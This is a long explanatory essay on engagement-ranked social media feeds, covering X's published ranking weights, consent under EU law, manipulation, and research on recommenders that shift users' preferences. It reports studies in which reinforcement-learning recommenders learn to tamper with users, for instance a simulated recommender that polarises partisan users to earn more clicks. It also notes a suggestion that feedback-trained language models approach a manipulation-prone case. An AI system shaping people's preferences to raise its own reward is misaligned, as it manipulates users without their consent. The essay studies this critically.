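# Engagement-optimised platforms and the shaping of user behaviour without explicit consent

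## How engagement-based ranking works and what consent to it would mean

Most large social platforms use engagement-based ranking to choose which posts and videos each person sees, and in what order. Software called a recommender system estimates how likely a user is to react to each available item and puts the items with the highest combined estimates at the top. Engagement means any recorded behaviour that the platform counts as success, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. The main alternative is the chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. Meta still offers one on Facebook, in a separate tab.

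Some kind of selection is hard to avoid, since the accounts and groups most people follow produce more posts than they could read in one sitting. The dispute is about side effects, because a system that predicts behaviour also determines what people see next and so may alter their habits, moods and opinions. Someone who taps "I agree" when opening an account has probably not thought about these effects.

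### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its default feed, For You, which makes its ranking the easiest to follow. According to the description X updated in May 2026, when someone opens the app, the system fetches their recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from everything else on X. A neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the system selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool of candidates at a few thousand posts.

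TikTok's feed can start before a user follows any accounts. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues contrast this with services where new users first choose friends or accounts to follow.

X first filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's history to estimate the probability of each possible reaction to each remaining post. The May description lists fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking, as well as unwelcome ones such as blocking the author or reporting the post. X has removed all hand-designed inputs, so the model learns what counts as relevant from people's past behaviour.

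The model also scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent, but it means the prediction step cannot account for how seeing twenty similar posts in a row might affect someone.

Next, the system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Final filters remove deleted posts, spam and violent material. According to JOPR, 50 posts remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen, and the extra 15 allow for posts that the final filters remove.

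The system adds whatever the user does next, including pausing on a post without touching it, to the history it fetches for later requests. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the model on the accumulated responses, which changes its estimates. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, states that the models and their inputs change frequently as the system learns. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, states that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends.

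### The weighted sum

The scoring rule fits on one line:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum covers every reaction the model predicts. If a like were worth one point and a comment fifteen, the score would be the number of points the platform could expect, on average, from showing this post to this user.

Here is an invented example, with two posts and three reactions.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
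|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Post A might be a holiday photograph that people like and scroll past, and Post B a remark that they argue about. With equal weights, A comes first. With weights of 1, 15 and 30, B comes first by a wide margin, though the users and their predicted reactions are the same. The share weight doesn't affect the order, because both posts are equally likely to be shared. B overtakes A once the comment weight passes 2.

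People at the company choose the ranking weights, which determine what spreads. Facebook made such a choice when it changed its weights in 2018.

X published the weights its ranking formula gives each signal in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, and that the formula doesn't count what other people have done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. If the model gives this viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47 per cent chance of a like. The weight for reports has to be large to make any difference because reports are rare.

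The system then adjusts the summed score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of theirs. The system can also raise a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, so that new authors have some chance of being seen.

The weights also change. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, when Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the 2023 file had already changed once since its release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the penalty for a predicted "not interested" as it went from −43.2 in August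 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps.

Whether the penalty for "not interested" has grown, as Mick says, depends on what it is compared with. Measured in likes, it fell from about 86 to about 79, because the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. It grew relative to a reply between two people who follow each other, which was worth 20 points at both dates. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so a single weight from a single release is not very informative.

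All these figures are uncertain. Outsiders cannot confirm that the platform runs the published code, as several Slashdot commenters pointed out. Mick could not tell whether one new rule was live, because the last switch for it is missing from the public files. JOPR and Mick, who both read the code with AI help, also counted differently. JOPR found about 60 predictions, and Mick found 31 scores.

Other companies describe their ranking formulas but don't publish the weights. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals, and it groups the predictions by how useful it finds them. TikTok describes its score as an estimate of how likely a user is to interact with a video.

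### Why platforms rank by engagement

Every scroll by every user produces engagement data at almost no extra cost, and a team testing a new ranking rule can see how clicks change within days. Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of X's feed, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main metric because it is easy to measure.

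Platforms also profit from engagement because they sell advertising, and every extra minute of attention makes room for more of it. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes the system's ultimate goal as maximising time in the app and bringing people back. To serve that goal, TikTok's engineers proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags, because bored users would leave.

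Engagement can still be a useful guide to what people want, and the case for it is better than critics tend to allow. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices because choosing requires people to give something up, unlike answering a questionnaire. People also misreport their preferences. They say in a survey that they want documentaries and then spend the evening watching comedy, and it is not obvious that the survey answer better reflects what they want. Few people answer surveys, and those who do differ from those who don't. Nobody can state a preference for a hobby or a musician they have never heard of, but a feed can show them one and measure their response. Behaviour may also be the only evidence available for most of the thousands of posts a system has to rank in an instant.

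Meta collects stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked. It surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time", trains models to predict their answers, and uses those predictions in ranking alongside others. It defends its use of behavioural signals by saying that sharing a post can indicate that the user found it valuable, and that it combines many predictions because no single one is a perfect gauge.

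The argument is weakest where it infers what users want from what they react to. People also reply to posts that annoy them, and an angry reply hardly shows that they want more of the same. Stanford HAI reports that Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, compared the answers with the users' feeds, and found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values.

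A second, less obvious gap is that behaviour can supply the probabilities in the formula but not the weights. Click data can't show how many likes a comment is worth until somebody decides the feed's purpose, which could be longer sessions, better survey answers or fewer people quitting after a year. According to JOPR, the weights on X partly correct for how common each action is, which is sensible engineering but doesn't determine what the feed is for.

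### Three things a user might agree to

Explicit consent is specific, informed and freely given agreement to a stated practice. Continuing to use a platform or accepting its general terms does not count as explicit consent. A user of a ranked feed could explicitly consent to the platform's use of their personal data, to personalised ranking, or to being changed by the ranking.

People can reasonably accept one of these and refuse another. Someone may be glad to have recipes and football sorted to their taste but object to a company recording every pause. Someone else may like the sorting and not mind the record, but object strongly if a year of sorted posts left them angrier about politics. That would be a preference shift, a change that the system's choices cause in what a user wants or believes. Preference shifts do not require personal data, since a feed that showed everyone the same most-shared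 posts could also cause them.

Terms of service usually mention data use and ranking, but users accept them with a single tap, together with clauses on copyright and on which courts hear disputes. Consent given this way is not specific, because it covers every clause at once. It is also not very free for a person whose friends are all on the platform, because refusing means having no account.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, defines consent much as above, as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Users can withdraw it at any time. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data, and a company may rely on another, such as the needs of a contract or its own legitimate interests. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the contract ground in 2023, in Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt, when it said that personalised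 content, though useful to the user, did not appear necessary for providing a social network. The GDPR also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, including predicting their interests or behaviour. Estimating the chance that someone will like a post fits that definition well.

Personalised ranking is the subject of two articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. Article 27, in the text that Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, has three parts:

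- Platforms must set out in their terms, in "plain and intelligible language", the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options that users have to change them.
- The explanation must show why the system suggests certain information. It must include at least the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".
- Where a platform offers several ways of ordering items, users must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

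Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide "at least one option" that is "not based on profiling", as the GDPR defines profiling (quoted from Prighter's copy of the text).

Both articles require much less than consent. The law firm Freshfields reads Article 27 as not requiring platforms to list every parameter or explain how they weight them. On that reading, the company in the invented example could raise the weight on comments from 1 to 15 without publishing either figure, though it would still have to tell users why comments matter. X went further than the law requires when it released its weights.

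Article 38 lets users opt out of recommendations based on profiling but does not change the default, so a platform may profile everyone who does not seek out the setting. The alternative does not have to be a chronological feed. A list of the most popular videos in the country involves no profiling but still ranks items by engagement. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes the purpose of the two articles as transparency and controllability, which seems right. How much control users get depends on where the company puts the setting, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has complained to regulators that YouTube makes its non-profiling option hard to reach.

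Nothing in the terms, the GDPR or these two DSA articles requires a platform to ask users whether they consent to being changed by its ranking. A company can handle personal data lawfully, explain its ranking parameters, offer an alternative feed and still shift what its users want. Other parts of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. This brings such effects before a regulator but doesn't give individual users any say.

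Consent to being changed is ordinary in other settings. A person who installs an app to give up smoking agrees to a specific change and can judge whether it is happening. For users to consent to a feed in the same way, the platform would have to tell them which changes are likely (longer sessions, say, or stronger feelings about politics) and roughly how large they are, and offer much the same service to those who decline. The company would need to know the effects first, and researchers still disagree about many of them. Withdrawing consent is also a problem, because a user who turns profiling off can keep the habits that a year of it produced. Satisfaction after the fact is weak evidence of consent, because the ranking may have altered the standard by which the user judges the feed.

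### Influence and manipulation

Newspapers, teachers and friends also change people without asking for their explicit consent. Requiring consent to every influence would be absurd, so anyone who objects to engagement-based ranking for lack of consent has to explain which influences wrong the people they affect.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence on a person's decisions. It typically exploits a vulnerability in how that person decides, such as a bias, a fear or a passing mood. Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives someone reasons to weigh, and coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives with the target's knowledge. They argue that digital platforms make manipulation easier because a company can learn individual weaknesses from data and adjust what each person sees.

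By this definition, engagement-based ranking is not manipulation merely because it is effective. A football fan who gets football clips, and knows why, could easily explain how the feed is influencing them. The harder case is a person who is unhappy about their body and whose feed fills up late at night with posts about dieting, because similar posts held their attention before. They know that software orders the feed, but not which of their own reactions brought a post to the top. Meta's list of signals includes the time of day where the user is, how long they spend looking at photos and the battery level of their device. None of these signals is sinister on its own, but users cannot see how they are being used while scrolling.

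Defenders of ranking can argue that nobody manipulated the user, because no engineer picked that user out and the model only followed a pattern in the data. This defence gets weaker once a company has seen the pattern and kept the weights that produce it, which is one reason evidence of what companies knew matters so much. Publishing the weights is a better defence, but only a partial one. Anyone can read X's weights, but they can't tell from a coefficient in a configuration file why they are seeing a particular post.

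The DSA bans a narrower kind of manipulation. According to the European Parliament's summary, it prohibits misleading interfaces, or "dark patterns". EDRi invokes that ban against YouTube because the setting for reaching the alternative feed is hard to find. The complaint does not address the order of the videos.

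## Theory: when maximising engagement rewards changing the user

The weighted sum behind a ranked feed treats the user as fixed, because it has no term for the chance that seeing a post changes the user slightly. Theorists who study preference shift instead model the user as a state, meaning everything about a person that determines how they respond, and let each recommendation alter that state. The results depend a lot on the period over which the system maximises engagement. A system that maximises the next click gains nothing from changing the user in a way that increases clicks next week, but one that maximises clicks over a year may gain a great deal.

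### A user with two states

Suppose a feed holds two kinds of item, moderate and provocative. A "mild" user clicks an average of 0.5 times on a moderate item and 0.3 times on a provocative one. Each provocative item also has a 0.2 chance of making the user permanently "hooked". A hooked user averages 0.8 clicks on a provocative item and still averages 0.5 on a moderate one. These numbers are invented.

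A system that maximises the next click shows the mild user moderate items, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and the user stays mild.

Now let the system maximise discounted long-run engagement. This is the sum of all future clicks, where each step into the future multiplies a click's value by a discount factor, here 0.9. A stream of moderate items is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0. A user who is already hooked is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.0. The value V of always showing provocative items to a mild user is the 0.3 clicks earned now plus the discounted value of whichever user comes out the other side:

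V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8.0 + 0.8 × V)

Solving for V gives about 6.2, which is more than 5.0, so the better policy is to show people items they like less. Hooking a user takes five provocative items on average and loses 0.2 clicks on each, about one click in all. After that, every item earns 0.3 clicks more than a moderate one, so the platform recovers the loss within four items.

| Discount factor | Always moderate | Always provocative |
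|---|---|---|
| 0 (next click only) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 78 |

Which policy is better changes at a discount factor of about 0.77. Nobody at the company has to intend the change in the user, or even know about it. The engineers choose clicks as the reward and pick a discount factor. The 0.2 is a fact about people, which the system learns from data.

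*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for changes that are certain and irreversible. If the changed user brings in a higher average reward than any policy could earn without changing the user, the change is always worth causing over a long enough horizon.

But a long horizon can also protect the user. If each hooked user has a 10 per cent chance of leaving for good after every item, a hooked user is worth 4.2 instead of 8.0, the provocative policy is worth 3.8, and the far-sighted system sticks to moderate items. Any chance of leaving above about 3.4 per cent is enough to produce this result. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with clickbait, which wins the next click but loses the user's trust. Only a system that looks ahead will take that loss into account, and they note that avoiding clickbait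 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A short horizon does not always keep the user mild, either. If mild users gave provocative items 0.6 clicks, a next-click system would show those items straight away and hook people by accident. Even with the original numbers, a feed that includes one provocative item in a hundred, perhaps to test new material, will hook the average user after 500 items. The next-click system then switches to provocative items, because they now get 0.8 clicks and other items get 0.5. Its objective gives no credit for changing the user, but the user ends up with the same feed as under a long horizon.

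### User tampering

The far-sighted system in the example raises its long-run reward by changing the user rather than serving the user's existing preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence.

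Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the problem as a causal diagram. On the intended path, a recommendation affects the record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's real interests. Reading can change those interests, so a second path runs from the recommendation to the hidden interests, then to later clicks and the reward.

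They call tampering "learnable" if the system can influence the hidden interests and doing so would raise its reward. A system exploits user tampering if its learned policy ever recommends something different from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In the two-state example, when the 0.2 is set to zero, the far-sighted system goes back to showing mild users moderate items, so its switch to provocative ones was tampering. The next-click system's policy is the same in both worlds.

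The second path is difficult to close because a recommender needs a record of past reactions to work, and hidden interests affect the reward through that record. Engineers could instead fit a model of the user's preferences once and reward the system for showing what that model predicts the user would click. But someone who later took up politics of their own accord would still see very little of it.

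Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a system would learn to tamper. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Whenever a partisan user received an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's items rose, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. They simplified this effect from research suggesting that heavy exposure to opposing views can polarise people further.

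They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. It learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it tried centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing items, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing items, which the user now liked more than before. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. The simulation had no way to polarise centrists, and the recommender gave them what they liked. The pattern also appeared with partisan users the system had not been trained on.

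This shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an opportunity without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't show that real feeds contain one, since Kasirzadeh and Evans added the polarising effect themselves and made it strong enough for exploiting it to raise the reward within 30 items. They also tested a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it earned a similar reward to the learned policy. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the tampering policy when a harmless one was nearly as good. It is also mildly encouraging, since a company in that position would give up very little by ruling tampering out.

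### Short-sighted systems that change people anyway

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that keeping recommenders short-sighted, an obvious remedy, is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting the same users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

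They distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. In the two-state example, the incentive to hook people is present whatever the discount factor, because hooked users click more, but it is not revealed when the objective counts only the next click.

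Krueger and colleagues tested how well the incentive to change future conditions stays hidden, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so that only immediate reward counted and the agent should never cooperate. With ordinary training it almost never did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but those that cooperated scored well because of their own earlier cooperation, and so they were copied. In large populations, cooperation became common.

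Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of remaining users change faster. This effect on users appeared only in learners with an accuracy above about 60 per cent. Some shift was inevitable in this environment, so the finding concerns only its speed and extent. The researchers tried to prevent the effect by rotating the learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

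Companies do something similar by hand. A platform that runs several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most return visits is selecting over a month-long horizon, even if each ranker predicts only the next click. The analogy is loose, because the simulations compared many more versions, and did so repeatedly. Still, the discount factor in the training code doesn't alone determine the time horizon of the whole process.

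*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a feedback loop changes people without selection or planning. All but one of the researchers worked at Facebook. Their recommender describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score, which is positive if the user will probably like the item. The key assumption is that people shown an item drift a little further in the direction they already leaned. The system updates its estimate to match and recommends accordingly, and the user drifts again.

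Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences, and that the slightest preference pushes the system away from it. In their simulations, the chance of liking any item moved towards either zero or one. They also made 1 per cent of the items "problematic" and gave the user a leaning towards them. The recommender showed more and more of these items, even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the stock. It reached them through ordinary items that resembled them. Updating the system's picture of the user more slowly helped.

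The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. Kalimeris and colleagues define the user's true preference as always slightly more extreme than the system's estimate, so the estimate can never match it. The model also doesn't account for people getting bored of a topic.

Unusually for this literature, they also ran a live experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users if more than a quarter of the videos shown to them in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For a treatment group of 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. The treated users saw less and less borderline material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

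That result is evidence against the idea that engagement and harm always rise together. The ranker had served a type of video so often that the company increased engagement by showing less of it. The experiment did not measure preferences, so we can't tell from it whether these users had drifted towards borderline videos or the system had misjudged them from the start.

### When preferences stay fixed

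Misjudging what users want can harm them even if their preferences don't change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The guest's preferences stay the same throughout, but the host infers them from the wrong behaviour.

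Their formal model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". System 2 decides whether to open the app at all. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and then the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing, then for anyone who opens the app:

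expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants and the second covers the overrun. Longer sessions can come from either part.

For illustration, suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, the user looks at five items and gains 2.5. The platform then finds content that stretches the session to 7.5 items. If the content does this by holding the user's real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.87, the user gains 3.75. If it does this by raising p to about 0.71, the user's gain falls to zero. The platform records 7.5 items in both cases.

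Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, engagement is highest at the setting that leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. If p rises any further, the user does better by staying away, so engagement falls from its maximum straight to zero. The platform would get no warning from return visits, because in this model the user keeps coming back right up to that point. The paper compares the sudden departure to going "cold turkey".

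None of this depends on greed, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. They also don't treat all compelling content as bad. If the most compelling items are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit to users rise together at first, then diverge.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues choose to count only system 2's preferences as real, and someone who enjoys an hour of idle scrolling might disagree. They also assume that people know how much longer than intended they tend to stay, and take this into account before opening the app. People who underestimate it could keep coming back even though using the app leaves them worse off.

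### Measuring a shift and judging it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before a recommender is launched, how it would change its users' preferences. They train a model on past records of what people were shown and what they chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would evolve under the new recommender.

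They flag suspicious shifts by comparing the simulated preferences with two reference points that they consider fairly safe. The first is users' initial preferences. The second is how those preferences would have evolved if the feed had shown items at random, which they call the natural shift. Each comparison measures how much the items a user chose would have been worth to someone with the reference preferences.

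They tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the answer. The users' tastes were points on a circle, and in two regions of it users chose more predictably, which let a recommender earn more from them. These are the scores when the researchers had full knowledge of how the simulated users worked:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
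|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users into one region of the circle, where they chose items they would earlier have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the two comparisons to the training objective kept users much closer to both reference points. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-run system, a loss that few companies would consider slight, although the researchers describe it that way.

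In practice a company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. With that model, the method still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-run system, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. Making such a system look better than it is is an unfortunate error for a safety check. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-run system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that. A random feed is also a questionable standard for natural change, since without the platform people would choose books, friends and television programmes for themselves.

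A deeper problem, which better data won't solve, is that changing a user's preferences also changes the standard by which the user judges the change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees takes away 100 points of satisfaction and makes him a believer, and each one after that adds 100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, while the converted Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best for both.

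The same difficulty arises with the two-state user, because the mild and hooked states rank the feeds differently. If clicks stand for value, an endless provocative feed is worth 3.0 by the mild user's standard and 8.0 by the hooked user's, while a moderate feed is worth 5.0 by both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each. Adding up a person's satisfaction as they feel it, which is roughly what a reinforcement learning recommender does with clicks, rewards the system for converting Bob. Letting the final self decide is worse, since it leaves the system free to manipulate him, and they suggest that language models trained on human feedback come close to this case. Going by the initial self holds people to their old preferences. If Bob was a believer when the system first learned his preferences, it would pull him back every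 time he began to doubt. This rule can even make people miserable by giving them what they used to want, as with a man who wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

Their most cautious rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as doing nothing, and for Bob the only such policy is doing nothing.

They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our reaction. If a child hates piano lessons at first but later loves them, most people would be glad that somebody insisted. The mathematics is the same as for the conspiracy theories, so what makes only one of these influences acceptable must lie outside the model, perhaps in how the change came about or whether anyone agreed to it. This makes agreement in advance attractive, although it too lets the earlier self decide.

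### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

The tampering argument matters most if real recommenders plan over long periods, but the published evidence suggests that most do so only to a limited degree. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method for recommendation, describes traditional systems as typically greedy, one-step models and calls moving an industrial system to reinforcement learning costly and risky. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that recommenders in the industry commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item and show the highest-scoring items. X's published formula fits that description.

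YouTube is the best-known exception. In 2019, its researchers published a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews the results. One correction for bias in the training data nearly tripled the number of suggestions from outside the historically top-ranked videos, and another raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. The researchers assumed that recommendations change users over time, but the survey notes that they never isolated this effect, so the gains may have come entirely from a better choice of candidates. YouTube had the kind of system that is a concern in theory, but outsiders can't tell whether its long horizon made any difference.

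*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a more recent long-horizon design, which uses reinforcement learning to optimise for the lifelong value of interactions between a user and an author.

Other companies optimise for long-term engagement without full reinforcement learning. *Impatient Bandits* describes a recommender that combines a prediction of whether a user will click on an item with a prediction of its "stickiness", meaning how strong a listening habit the user will form with it. At Pinterest, where people save images, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a method that favours items users are likely to save and come back to. Its authors knew of no reinforcement learning system at Pinterest's scale that explicitly targeted long-term return visits and also identified which recommendations led to those visits.

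*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation method used at Pinterest. Its ideal objective is a discounted sum over time of whether the user comes back, which has the same form as the sum in the two-state example, with return visits in place of clicks. The team doesn't train on this objective directly, because return visits are rare, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. Instead, it uses substitutes that appear within a session. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation as the user moves from Pin to related Pin down what the team calls a "rabbit hole", giving later actions less weight. Another penalises Pins that people open and abandon in under a second. The method now runs on Pinterest's home feed, related Pins, search and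 notifications, and live tests showed gains in engagement and retention.

A reward of this kind gives an item credit for what the user does afterwards. If an item changes people so that they save more items during the same session, the ranker will favour it, even though nobody has trained the ranker to plan. A change that takes months to show would mostly not affect the reward.

To choose their substitutes, Wang and colleagues looked at people who had been active on Pinterest for at most one day a week in each of the past two weeks, and searched for behaviour that predicted a move to at least three days a week in each of the next two. About 4 per cent made the move. Saving items and exploring a topic in depth were good signs. Skimming many topics was a bad sign, once the team allowed for how much each person had seen. In effect, the team was looking for behaviour that comes before a lasting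 change in the user, from an occasional visitor to a regular one.

That need not be sinister. Someone who starts planning a new kitchen will save a lot of pictures of kitchens and come back often, but Pinterest may have had no part in making them want one. Wang and colleagues also note that part of their evidence, a chain from deeper actions to longer sessions and quicker returns, is observational, not causal. But this measure counts a visitor as a success whether they found something useful or picked up a habit they would rather not have. Telling these cases apart would take evidence about what users wanted before and after.

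## Experiments that changed real feeds: effects on political views and public discourse

Random assignment is the surest way to tell whether a feed changed people or attracted people who were already that way. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different feeds and later ask everyone the same questions. Because chance makes the groups similar at the start, a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the feeds.

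Since 2020, several teams have run experiments that changed people's real feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit. Most of them measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants rate these feelings in surveys on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also report effects in standard deviations to compare questions with different scales. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range past about 4 per cent of the other participants.

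### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta employees jointly ran the first large experiments, around the 2020 US presidential election. Three of them changed the feeds of consenting American adults from 24 September to 23 December, each with more than 20,000 participants. Meta could not block publication, but it helped shape the questions and methods. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) quotes the project's official observer, Michael Wagner, who thought Meta's influence on the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

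In the first experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for some participants (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These participants used the platforms much less. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, compared with 37 per cent more for those with the chronological feed. The chronological group's daily time was therefore about a fifth lower than the ranked group's.

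Iyer reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Political content increased on both platforms. Guess and colleagues nevertheless found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The second experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Polarisation did not change significantly. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, though this may not hold for all users. Some people seem to get news from reshares, even though reshares also spread rumours.

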